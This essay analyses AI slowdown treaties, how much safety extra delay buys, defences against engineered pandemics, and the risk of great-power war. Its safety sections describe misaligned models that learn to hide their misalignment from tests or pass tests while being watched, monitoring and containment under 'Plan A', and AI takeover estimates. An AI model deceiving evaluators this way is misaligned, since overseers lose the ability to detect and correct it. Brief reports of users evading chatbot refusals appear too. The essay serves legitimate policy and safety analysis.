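Finke imagines a treaty between the NATO countries and China that limits the compute used for training and raises the limit in steps. He grades possible conditions for raising it on four qualities. Accuracy means that the condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies are trying to game it. Verifiability means that everyone can tell whether the condition holds. The others are how much freedom it leaves to governments and whether earlier treaties have used something similar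 successfully. These are some of his grades:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Governments' freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No incidents caused by AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

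A "medium" rating for accuracy seems too high for the absence of incidents. Finke himself points out that we can learn little about more capable models from safe years with limited ones, and that anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose.

Progress in safety is the condition that matters, but nobody knows how to define enough progress. An agreement could require consensus from a council of experts, a mathematical proof that a system can't cause certain harms, or evidence that a capable model survives determined attempts to misuse it. None of these would be sufficient alone, and governments might not accept a council that was more or less cautious than they were.

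Finke therefore recommends applying the limits at once, for five years, and settling the conditions for relaxing them later. During those five years, a new organisation would propose conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members still couldn't agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. The notice period is that long because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. If it were longer, members might still be bound by the limits after an outsider had built what it needed to catch up.

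This is a sensible way to start while nobody can write the conditions. Countries did something similar in the ozone negotiations, where they first agreed to do research and accepted binding cuts later. The weakness is that a government that wants to race can refuse every proposed condition for five years, vote against the extension, and then be free of the limits without having broken the treaty. If the limits instead stayed in force until the members agreed to relax them, a government that wanted to keep them could block that agreement just as easily, and some countries would never sign.

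## How much safety extra time buys, and what waiting costs

An agreement that lasted ten years would be long enough for some safety plans and far too short for others. Amodei asks for an extra year or two, Kokotajlo thinks a few years might be enough if trustworthy AI systems helped with the research, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) plans for decades. They are all judging roughly the same technology, but they differ mainly over whether developers would notice a dangerous fault and how much of the safety research AI could do.

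### Faults that nobody can see

A short delay makes most sense if developers can detect dangerous faults. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues that even if nobody can solve alignment, developers can catch misaligned models and fix them. They would check a model for warning signs, go back a few steps in its development whenever they found any, and try again. The essay hypothesizes that fairly few rounds would probably produce a model with no remaining warning signs, and that such a model would very likely be aligned, though it acknowledges that this is uncertain.

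Kokotajlo's worry about hidden failures is an objection to the last step. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that developers retrain 100 misaligned models. The retraining fixes 80 of them and teaches the other 20 to hide their misalignment. All 100 pass the tests, and repeating the same tests for another year would not reveal the 20 that are still misaligned. Extra time helps with those 20 only if researchers use it to invent better tests, such as tests that identify a model's goals from its internal workings.

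This is also why the good behaviour of today's models shows little about how hard the rest of alignment will be. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* rates most current language models as pretty well aligned, but its author is still very worried, because the remaining difficulty depends on whether all the faults developers have to train away are easy to detect.

Kokotajlo has other reasons to expect that making AI safe will take a long time. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, he says that the basic design of AI may change several times before superintelligence, and each change could require new safety work. He also expects "safety taxes". An aligned model may need more compute or a longer training run than an unaligned one, just as a car with seat belts and airbags costs more than one without. He thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence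 at the maximum possible speed.

Amodei claims only that one or two more years would greatly reduce the risk. That is plausible if most faults are visible and developers lack the time to fix them. If the worst faults are hidden, two more years of the same work would reduce the risk much less.

### How much of the research AI could do

*Introducing Plan A* predicts that researchers will get useful research out of AI systems they don't yet trust. Under the plan, guarded data centres would have network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch every action and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers would also deliberately create misaligned models under tight control, to learn what such models do and whether they could escape.

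These precautions might stop a system from escaping, but they don't show whether its research is any good. People still have to check the results, which limits how much time AI can save. Suppose alignment would take human researchers 50 years, and AI can do 90% of the work 100 times faster while people do the rest at the old speed. The job then takes about five and a half years. If people have to do half the work, it takes about 25. These figures are invented, but the two results are close to Kokotajlo's few years and MIRI's decades. The two cases differ only in how much AI work people can use without slowly checking it themselves.

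We can't infer that share from the speed-up METR measured at Anthropic in 2026, because the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Some alignment research consists of such tasks. For example, an AI system can search for more examples of a known fault, and a person can quickly confirm what it finds. But nobody can test today whether a method would still work on a superintelligence. AI systems could therefore speed up capabilities research, where a benchmark score soon shows whether an idea worked, more than the hardest safety research. If so, racing ahead to get AI systems that are better at research would widen the gap between capabilities and safety that those systems are supposed to close.

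### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates the chance of an AI takeover under five levels of effort in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). Plan A needs strong international cooperation and provides ten years for safety work while capabilities rise slowly. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety and then hands the work over to AI, perhaps in a rather improvised way. Plan D has only a small team with limited compute inside a company, and in Plan E hardly anyone makes a serious effort. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

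The difference of 68 percentage points is much too large to attribute to time alone, because the plans also assume different people in charge. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, for example, describes Plan C as a world where a responsible company leads and is willing to make large sacrifices. Careful leaders would probably use a year better than careless ones. Even if ten extra years accounted for the whole difference, each year would remove just under seven points on average, and the early years would probably remove more than the later ones.

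Greenblatt also considered how likely each plan is, and concluded that people should work mainly on Plans C and D. This fits the sum in the first section, where a modest improvement on a likely path can matter more than a large improvement on an unlikely one. Nor would a decade remove the danger. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world carries out his own team's Plan A, about twice Greenblatt's figure for a similar plan. (Greenblatt counts only takeovers by AI, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.)

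### Risks that add up and risks taken once

People face other dangers while they wait. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks, which people run for as long as they stay in a dangerous situation, from step risks, which they run once by making a change. Nuclear war is a state risk, because each additional year brings another chance of it. Building superintelligence is mainly a step risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) uses Toby Ord's term for a step risk, "transition risk".

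If superintelligence would protect people from engineered pandemics and great-power war, delaying it leaves them exposed to those dangers for longer while researchers try to reduce the risk of creating it. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of the others, and to increase it if the risk from AI is low. The result also depends on how quickly the risk from AI falls during the delay, and if that risk doesn't fall at all, delay doesn't make people safer.

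A simple model shows how these fit together. It is illustrative, and nobody has measured its numbers. Building superintelligence at once carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, and safety research halves that risk about every three and a half years, so that after *t* years of delay it is

*R*(*t*) = 0.5 · exp(−*t*/5).

Other dangers cause a catastrophe at a rate of *b* a year until somebody builds superintelligence, which then ends them if it goes well. The chance of getting through both is

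*S*(*t*) = exp(−*bt*) · (1 − *R*(*t*)).

The table gives the total chance of catastrophe, 1 − *S*(*t*).

| Years of delay | Risk from AI when built | Total risk if *b* is 0.2% | Total risk if *b* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 40.9% | 41.1% | 41.5% |
| 2 | 33.5% | 33.8% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 18.4% | 19.2% | 22.4% |
| 10 | 6.8% | 8.6% | 15.6% |
| 12 | 4.5% | 6.8% | 15.3% |
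| 20 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 18.9% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 5.9% | 26.0% |

The first year of delay reduces the risk from AI by nine percentage points, but the eleventh reduces it by only about one. Amodei's two years would therefore reduce the risk more than any later two, but would still leave a total risk of about a third.

It pays to wait as long as another year raises the chance that superintelligence goes well by a larger proportion than *b*. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits this rule to Binder. In this model the best moment comes when *R* has fallen to *b*/(*b* + 0.2), which takes

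*t* = 5 · ln(0.5 · (*b* + 0.2)/*b*) years.

The best delay is about 20 years if *b* is 0.2% and about 12 if *b* is 1%. Halving the initial risk shortens it by about three and a half years. If *b* is 1%, the best delay is less than four years for an initial risk of 10%, and zero for an initial risk below 5%.

The timing doesn't need to be exact. If *b* is 1%, any delay between 8 and 15 years keeps total risk within two percentage points of its minimum. The present mistake is delaying too little, but delaying too long would also be harmful, since waiting 30 years instead of 12 raises total risk by almost 11 points.

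### If research stalls or the agreement breaks

The curve assumes that safety research keeps working at the same rate for decades and that nobody ends the delay early. Neither is likely. The next table drops each assumption in turn. It uses a 6% annual chance of collapse, which gives an agreement an even chance of lasting eleven years. Each cell gives the best planned delay, followed by the total risk.

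| Change to the model | If *b* is 0.2% | If *b* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years, 5% | 12 years, 15% |
| Research works four times more slowly | 51 years, 13% | 22 years, 33% |
| Research stops helping after five years | 5 years, 19% | 5 years, 22% |
| Agreement may break, and AI is then built with the safety reached so far | 20 years, 14% | 12 years, 21% |
| Agreement may break, and the scramble brings the risk back to 50% | 7 years, 26% | 6 years, 30% |

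If safety research is making slow but steady progress, people should wait longer, which is roughly how MIRI sees alignment. If progress has stopped, waiting only adds other risks, unless a new approach can restart it. Governments could easily mistake one situation for the other. After five years with few results, supporters of a halt would ask for more time, and opponents would say that waiting had been tried and hadn't worked.

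The risk that an agreement will collapse makes the best planned delay much shorter only if a collapse would leave the world worse off than an orderly end would have, for instance because developers with far more chips skip the precautions they have learned. If a collapse only forces people to build superintelligence with whatever safety they have reached, the best planned date doesn't change, because each year they do get is still worth having. Measures that make a collapse less harmful can therefore justify a longer agreement, even if they don't make a collapse less likely.

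### Counting the people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper counts ordinary deaths during a delay as a harm, alongside the catastrophes considered so far. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and ageing, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure nearly everything that kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves future generations for later work.

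In his simplest version, people alive today have on average 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that building it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) · 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* is below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

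This compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom allows people to wait while safety improves, the timing he finds optimal is far less reckless. The delays below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and assume an initial risk of 50%. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
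|---|---|---|---|
| All future years of life count equally | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of waiting | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life with superintelligence is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Each additional year of a long life matters a little less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

If safety research barely reduces the risk, small changes in values move the best delay from none to 29 years and back. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is between about 7 and 11 years in every row. So even someone who cares only about people now alive, and expects superintelligence to let those people live for centuries, has good reason to want a delay of most of a decade if they think the initial risk is about one half and research steadily reduces it. They would still accept a lot of danger, since the risk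 when superintelligence is built is 21% in the last row's middle case.

Bostrom's model and the illustrative one differ mainly in how harmful a year of delay is. If people have an average of 40 years left, each has a 2.5% chance of dying every year. With *b* at 2.5%, the illustrative model gives a best delay of about seven and a half years, compared with 20 for someone who counts only catastrophes and puts them at 0.2% a year. Much of the disagreement about timing is therefore about the moral question of whether an ordinary death during the delay should count the same as a share of human extinction.

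But Bostrom's annual death rate, *b*, of 2.5% is too high for a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, roughly 0.8% of everyone alive. Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over time to keep the mathematics simple, although most people die late in life. Under his assumption, 22% of today's population would die within ten years, compared with about 8% at the present rate. With *b* at 0.8%, the best delay in the illustrative model is about 13 years. The death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, so the right value of *b* is somewhere between 0.8% and 2.5%, but Bostrom's tables probably overstate the harm of delaying by a few years.

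### When to pause

In Bostrom's more detailed version, safety improves at different speeds at different times. Before anyone has built a system capable enough to deploy as superintelligence, researchers can only study weaker ones. Once they have the real system, he expects a burst of progress, because they can examine it and use it to help with safety work. In the cases he works through, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three to four months and 25% a year for the next year, so it nearly halves in about 16 months. After that, progress slows. Bostrom sums up his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": the best pause once the system exists is often between a few months and a few years, and it can even be worth reaching that point sooner.

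Plan A also calls for fairly quick progress to expert-level AI followed by a pause, but the pause would come before superintelligence and last five years. The hidden failures Kokotajlo describes are a good reason for the difference. Bostrom chose the rates of safety progress himself, and a burst of safety progress on the real system is much less likely if that system is deceiving the people who study it.

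The same problem affects his analysis of testing. He assumes that a system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 80% of the time, so the tests catch most dangerous systems. In one case, testing doubles the average pause from one and a half to three years, and superintelligence is built at an average risk of 11.5% instead of 15.1%. But a system that detected it was being tested could instead pass most reliably when it was most dangerous. Governments that relied on the tests would then end the pause sooner and with more confidence than they should.

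In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Haggstrom objects to the whole approach. He thinks it irresponsible of Bostrom to publish the calculation for existing people and postpone the one for future generations, especially as Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make people care about them. Bostrom notes that he showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best from an impersonal point of view if they reduce the risk of extinction. Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step.

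The objection about consent holds whatever the right numbers are, because a gamble can be good for people even when no one else has the right to take it for them. But the objection doesn't automatically favour delay. As Bostrom points out, old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so some might reasonably vote to go faster.

How much people lose by waiting also depends on what AI they can use during the slowdown. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stayed at today's level, it would change the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did. Expert-level systems could do far more, and if they cured major diseases during Plan A's pause, fewer people would die in each further year of waiting. In one of Bostrom's cases, with an initial risk of 50%, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the death rate drops to that of healthy 20-year-olds when the pause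 begins. He doubts that deaths would fall so quickly, because new treatments have to go through long trials. A halt at today's level would give up more of these benefits than Plan A's pause, and for longer.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military. A temporary pause could also become permanent, because whoever is in charge may always find a reason to wait a little longer. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to pause, since the pause ends when a rival catches up. But on the illustrative curve, a three-month pause of this kind would remove only about two percentage points of risk, while a ten-year agreement would remove 43. He can also imagine the United States and China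 suspending their large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. That would carry fewer of the dangers of a long prohibition, and if it lasted a year or two it would cover the steepest part of the curve.

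## Preventing engineered pandemics while AI is slowed

Engineered pandemics are one of the dangers people would still face during a slowdown. In the last section's illustrative model, reducing the combined risk of these dangers from 1% to 0.2% a year cut the total risk at the best delay from 15% to 5%. Better defences against pandemics could therefore make a long slowdown much safer. AI could also help more people make a pathogen, and a slowdown would prevent only some of that help.

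### Why slowing frontier AI is not enough

A slowdown limits what developers build next, but both Plan A and the draft treaty for a halt would leave existing models in use. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of private computers, and anyone who has the weights can try to remove the safeguards.

A slowdown does much more to prevent engineered pandemics if it starts early and also binds the developers of open-weight models, which trail the frontier by some months. Suppose the leading companies' models will reach a dangerous level of biological skill in 12 months, and open-weight models six months later. If every developer slows to half speed now, open-weight models reach that level in month 36 instead of month 18. But if only the leading companies pause, just after their own models reach it, open-weight models still do so in month 18.

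Specialised biological tools, some of which produce DNA sequences instead of text, are a separate problem. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to design complete genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses that infect bacteria, not people. The article adds that a fairly small model can do this if trained on good biological data, so a limit on the compute used for frontier training might not cover it.

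War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* says these tools can't invent a virus from nothing, though they already beat experts at some design tasks and let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses. People still need laboratory supplies to make anything. But NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that automated laboratories are removing the need for years of hands-on training and may let AI run experiments without people within a decade.

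A slowdown would delay general models that could plan and manage a project to engineer a pandemic from start to finish. How much danger that would prevent depends on how much today's models already help.

### The trial with 153 novices

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that biological attacks are rare because most people don't want to carry one out, and those who do seldom have the expertise and resources. The fear is that AI will supply the expertise.

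In written tests, AI already seems to have much of this knowledge. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a test of 322 questions about failed virology experiments. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored 55% to 61%. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But novices with AI scored only 28% on the virology test, far below the models on their own, so much of the models' knowledge never reached the people using them.

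Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the best models of mid-2025, with the biological safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that resemble parts of building a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

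Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

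The trial therefore suggests that a very large effect from those models is unlikely, but a modest one is possible. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, so the models' help may have been limited because people learn manual skills better by watching. But the models also frequently gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of a later analysis of the participants' conversations by the nonprofit SecureBio and RAND, an American think tank. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, which makes the result less reassuring about the future.

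The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they didn't ask anyone to carry out a whole project. But the models are now more than a year old, and the participants had only four hours of training in using them. The trial is also weak evidence about people who already have some skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, notes that AI's effect may depend on how much the user already knows. A trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so AI might help a few competent people much more than it helps many novices.

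OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons, though they had not shown that the models would. Companies also can't assume that nobody will ask for such help. Anthropic has since disclosed five cases in which users hid which country they were in while asking its Claude model for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins, according to War on the Rocks. Some of them may have hidden it only to get around a regional ban.

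### What forecasters expect

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic, whether from an accident or an attack, would kill more than 100,000 people. The table shows the experts' median estimates for 2028, from *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The last column shows the cumulative risk over eleven years, the length of Plan A's agreement, if the annual risk stayed the same.

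| Assumption | Risk in 2028 | Risk over eleven years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 15% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 13% |
| The same, with safeguards on closed models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% | 4% |

The experts thought the safeguards would remove about 90% of the risk that AI added in the third row. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

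A high score on the test turned out to be a poor guide to what novices could do in a laboratory, so it doesn't follow that the risk is now 1.5% a year. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a newer survey by the same institute. Unlike the earlier survey, it also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Before the trial's results came out, 77 forecasters gave a median risk of 0.3% for 2028. They expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning this, their median fell to 0.2%.

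If 25% of novices with AI succeeded in a new trial, compared with 5% without it, the forecasters would revise their median again, raising it to 0.7%. Repeating the trial with newer models would therefore be valuable, and a slowdown would leave more time to act on the results before the next generation of models arrived.

The forecasters behind these medians disagreed widely. In the first round of the newer survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more. The figures also describe disasters, most of which the world would probably recover from, so they can't go directly into the last section's model, which counts catastrophes.

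### Safeguards on models and their weights

Companies can train models to refuse dangerous requests, add filters that block them, and restrict the most capable biological systems to vetted users. These measures can stop careless or unskilled misuse of a company's own service. The leading companies already use them without needing a slowdown or a law, so a law would mainly make other companies do the same.

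Determined users can often get around chatbot safeguards. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reports that the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group. They said the restrictions were manageable in 2024, partly because they had accounts with several companies and could try another company's chatbot if one refused. However, they had used the chatbots to plan conventional attacks, and newer safeguards may work better. Filters also block legitimate biologists, which gives them a reason to switch to less restricted models.

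Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have tested another approach, which the newsletter also describes. During training, they steer knowledge about virology and other dangerous subjects into separate parts of the model, which they can then remove. In their experiments, removing those parts restricted the model's dangerous knowledge roughly as well as leaving that material out of the training data. The removal was also harder to reverse through further training than an existing method of making models forget. If the approach works on the most capable models, developers could release a model's weights without its most dangerous biological knowledge.

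Until then, rules on releasing weights are the only way to keep safeguards on a dangerous model. A national law can bind a country's own developers, but its citizens could still download a foreign model. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says China's AI industry relies more on open models than the US industry does and has done worse at preventing its models from giving dangerous biological answers. The US and China haven't agreed on any limit on releasing weights, and an effective limit would probably need both countries. It wouldn't require them to slow AI research, but slower progress at the frontier would give them more time to negotiate before open models became more dangerous.

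### Screening DNA orders

Biologists can order custom DNA from a supplier or make it on a benchtop machine. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with known dangerous sequences, check who the customer is, and refuse or investigate suspicious orders. Screening works regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any.

Many suppliers already screen voluntarily. Jason Gammack, who runs one of them, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the business.

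On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will take full effect in October 2027. Scientists who receive federal money for biological research will have to buy DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers, and those who break the rules could lose funding for up to five years. A federal agency will test the screening software. New benchtop machines will have to block any job that approved software hasn't authorised.

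NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the system workable but notes that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A future president could also revise it. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier, and members of both parties have introduced bills to require it. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis signed an open letter in June asking for mandatory screening.

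*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other gaps that experts see. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make misuse harder but some orders could still escape screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that ordering DNA isn't the only route to a dangerous pathogen.

A few suppliers that don't screen orders can undermine the screening done by the rest. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened and nine in ten of those would catch a particular order, someone who chose a supplier at random would be caught 72% of the time, but someone who knew which suppliers didn't screen would never be caught. Monrad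 and colleagues therefore also want to keep it unclear which suppliers might let an order through.

Screening needs national laws, and works best if many countries have them. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, so ChinaTalk proposes discussing screening in the US–China talks. An agreement on screening should be easier to reach than one on AI, because it would cost neither country much and wouldn't affect who leads in AI. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that screening may spread even without a treaty, if foreign suppliers have to screen to sell to Americans.

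Governments can pass these laws without slowing AI, but a slowdown would help screening keep up. Gammack warns that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles anything in the databases. Screening software therefore has to improve as the design tools do. The targets are set for 2030, the same year that superintelligence would arrive in Plan A's scenario if there were no deal.

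### Finding and containing an outbreak

If prevention fails, early detection gives people more time to respond. Researchers can look for unfamiliar genetic material in wastewater before doctors notice a pattern of illness. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days earlier means that one-eighth as many people are infected when the response begins. *Five Things* reports, in a news list drafted mostly by AI, that SecureBio's wastewater system can now distinguish harmless traces of biotechnology from worrying signs of an engineered pathogen. Such systems need steady funding and enough sampling sites, but they don't require a slowdown in AI and may not require a new law.

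Respirators and cleaner indoor air can help against an airborne pathogen before anyone has identified it. Filters and ventilation remove particles from the air, and ultraviolet light can kill airborne germs. If each infected person would normally infect three others, and respirators and air cleaning each halved transmission, that number would fall to 0.75 and the outbreak would shrink. The technology exists, but governments and employers have to buy respirators and install air-cleaning equipment before an outbreak. Building standards could require cleaner air. None of these measures depends on slowing AI, and they would also reduce deaths from ordinary respiratory diseases, so the money wouldn't be wasted if no attack came.

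Vaccines and drugs take longer. War on the Rocks argues that defence should be based on the ability to counter known viruses, because AI tools mostly modify existing ones. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparation, which would help in either a natural or a deliberate pandemic. In the autumn of 2026 the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. It is meant to speed up research on medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

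A badly designed slowdown could hold this work back. Vitalik Buterin argues in *My response to AI 2027* that defenders will have better AI too, which is a good reason to leave them access to the best existing models. But even if AI speeds up vaccine design, people still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine, while a virus can spread around the world in weeks. Defenders therefore benefit from more time to build factories and stockpiles before attackers get more capable tools.

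### Plan A's monitored zones

Plan A would still develop AI much more capable than today's, so it has to deal with a larger biological danger. *Introducing Plan A* warns that someone could use the technology behind a cancer cure to make a biological weapon. To address this, the plan would keep AI-driven industry inside the same monitored zones that stop one country from outgrowing another. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* quotes the scenario's description of one such zone in 2036, where a giant strip mine sits beside a "city-sized factory full of robots and empty of humans".

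The zones would give inspectors a manageable number of places to watch, and an accident in an automated laboratory would expose few workers. Each government would also have a strong reason to look for weapons work by its rival. But inspectors may find it hard to tell a weapons project from vaccine research, because both can use the same equipment.

The larger weakness is that a dangerous biological project doesn't need a city-sized factory. War on the Rocks describes a harmless experiment in which a small company redesigned part of a virus, and says that some university laboratories could do work on that scale. Zones can't contain every small laboratory outside them. Much of Plan A's protection would therefore have to come from keeping the most capable AI in monitored data centres, banning advanced open-weight models, and screening DNA everywhere, including in countries without a zone. The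 zones also arrive only in the 2030s, so they don't protect against models and tools that people acquire before then.

### If a pandemic is the first disaster

An engineered pandemic could be the first AI disaster, but it would be one of the least likely to lead to a slowdown. Any disaster would lead to one only if people saw that AI had caused it. For a pandemic, investigators would need to show that someone had engineered the pathogen, find out who released it, and then establish that AI had made a difference.

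They may not get past the first two steps. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American expert group, thinks methods of tracing a biological attack have improved since the anthrax letters of 2001 but the United States still isn't fully ready. AI could also design pathogens that existing methods can't trace. The company Radical Numerics says its AI model can distinguish natural pathogens from AI-engineered ones, which would help if true.

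The last step, showing that the person would have failed without AI, is harder still. A pathogen's genes might show that someone had altered it, but not that a chatbot had given the person advice. A company's records might show what the person asked its chatbot, but no company would have a record if they used an open-weight model on their own computer. Even a full transcript wouldn't settle whether they needed the help. Hong and colleagues compared 77 people who had AI with 76 who didn't and still couldn't tell whether it helped them to finish, and investigators of an attack would have only one case.

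Governments that couldn't establish AI's role in a pandemic would probably tighten the rules on laboratories and DNA suppliers, which makes sense whether or not AI was involved. Some would also want more capable AI quickly, to help find a vaccine. If travel stopped, inspectors might be unable to visit data centres, which would make any slowdown already in force harder to verify.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that RAND ran with 119 officials, analysts and other experts on a related scenario, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus starts a pandemic. Governments can also prepare for the investigation. The new American policy requires certified suppliers to keep records of DNA orders for at least eight years, and those records could lead investigators to a customer. AI companies could also preserve conversations that their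 biological filters flag, though users would lose some privacy and the measure would not cover models that people run at home.

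## Preventing great-power war while AI is slowed

War between the United States and China also remains a danger while people wait for superintelligence, and disputes over AI could help start it. A government might attack to stop a rival's AI project, or to enforce the agreement meant to make AI safe.

A slowdown changes both the yearly risk of war and the number of years people are exposed to it. In an invented example, a three-year race with a 3% chance of war each year carries a total risk of 8.7%, while an eleven-year slowdown with a 1% chance each year carries 10.5%. The slowdown would have to cut the yearly chance to about 0.8% to match the race. The example favors the race by assuming that it ends in a superintelligence that keeps the peace, but it still shows that supporters of a long slowdown have to address the risk of war.

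### Striking before a rival pulls ahead

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the main dangers of an AI race. A government that expects AI to give its rival a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take control of everyone else, has a reason to attack while it still can. The rival may promise not to use its AI that way, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it had the advantage.

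Fear of a rival's weapons has led people to consider preventive attacks before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, which suggests that such fear is often not enough to start a war.

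The fear may also be exaggerated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one generation ahead would be decisive. A country might need to be fifteen generations ahead, and its rival could prevent that by stealing its models. But a lead that wouldn't be decisive could still cause a war if a frightened rival expected it to be.

A verified slowdown that keeps the two countries level lowers the danger of war, because neither would lose its chance to act by waiting. A slowdown that preserves a large American lead helps less. The danger would return quickly if an agreement collapsed after years of chip production, since the accumulated chips could let one country gain in months a lead that used to take years.

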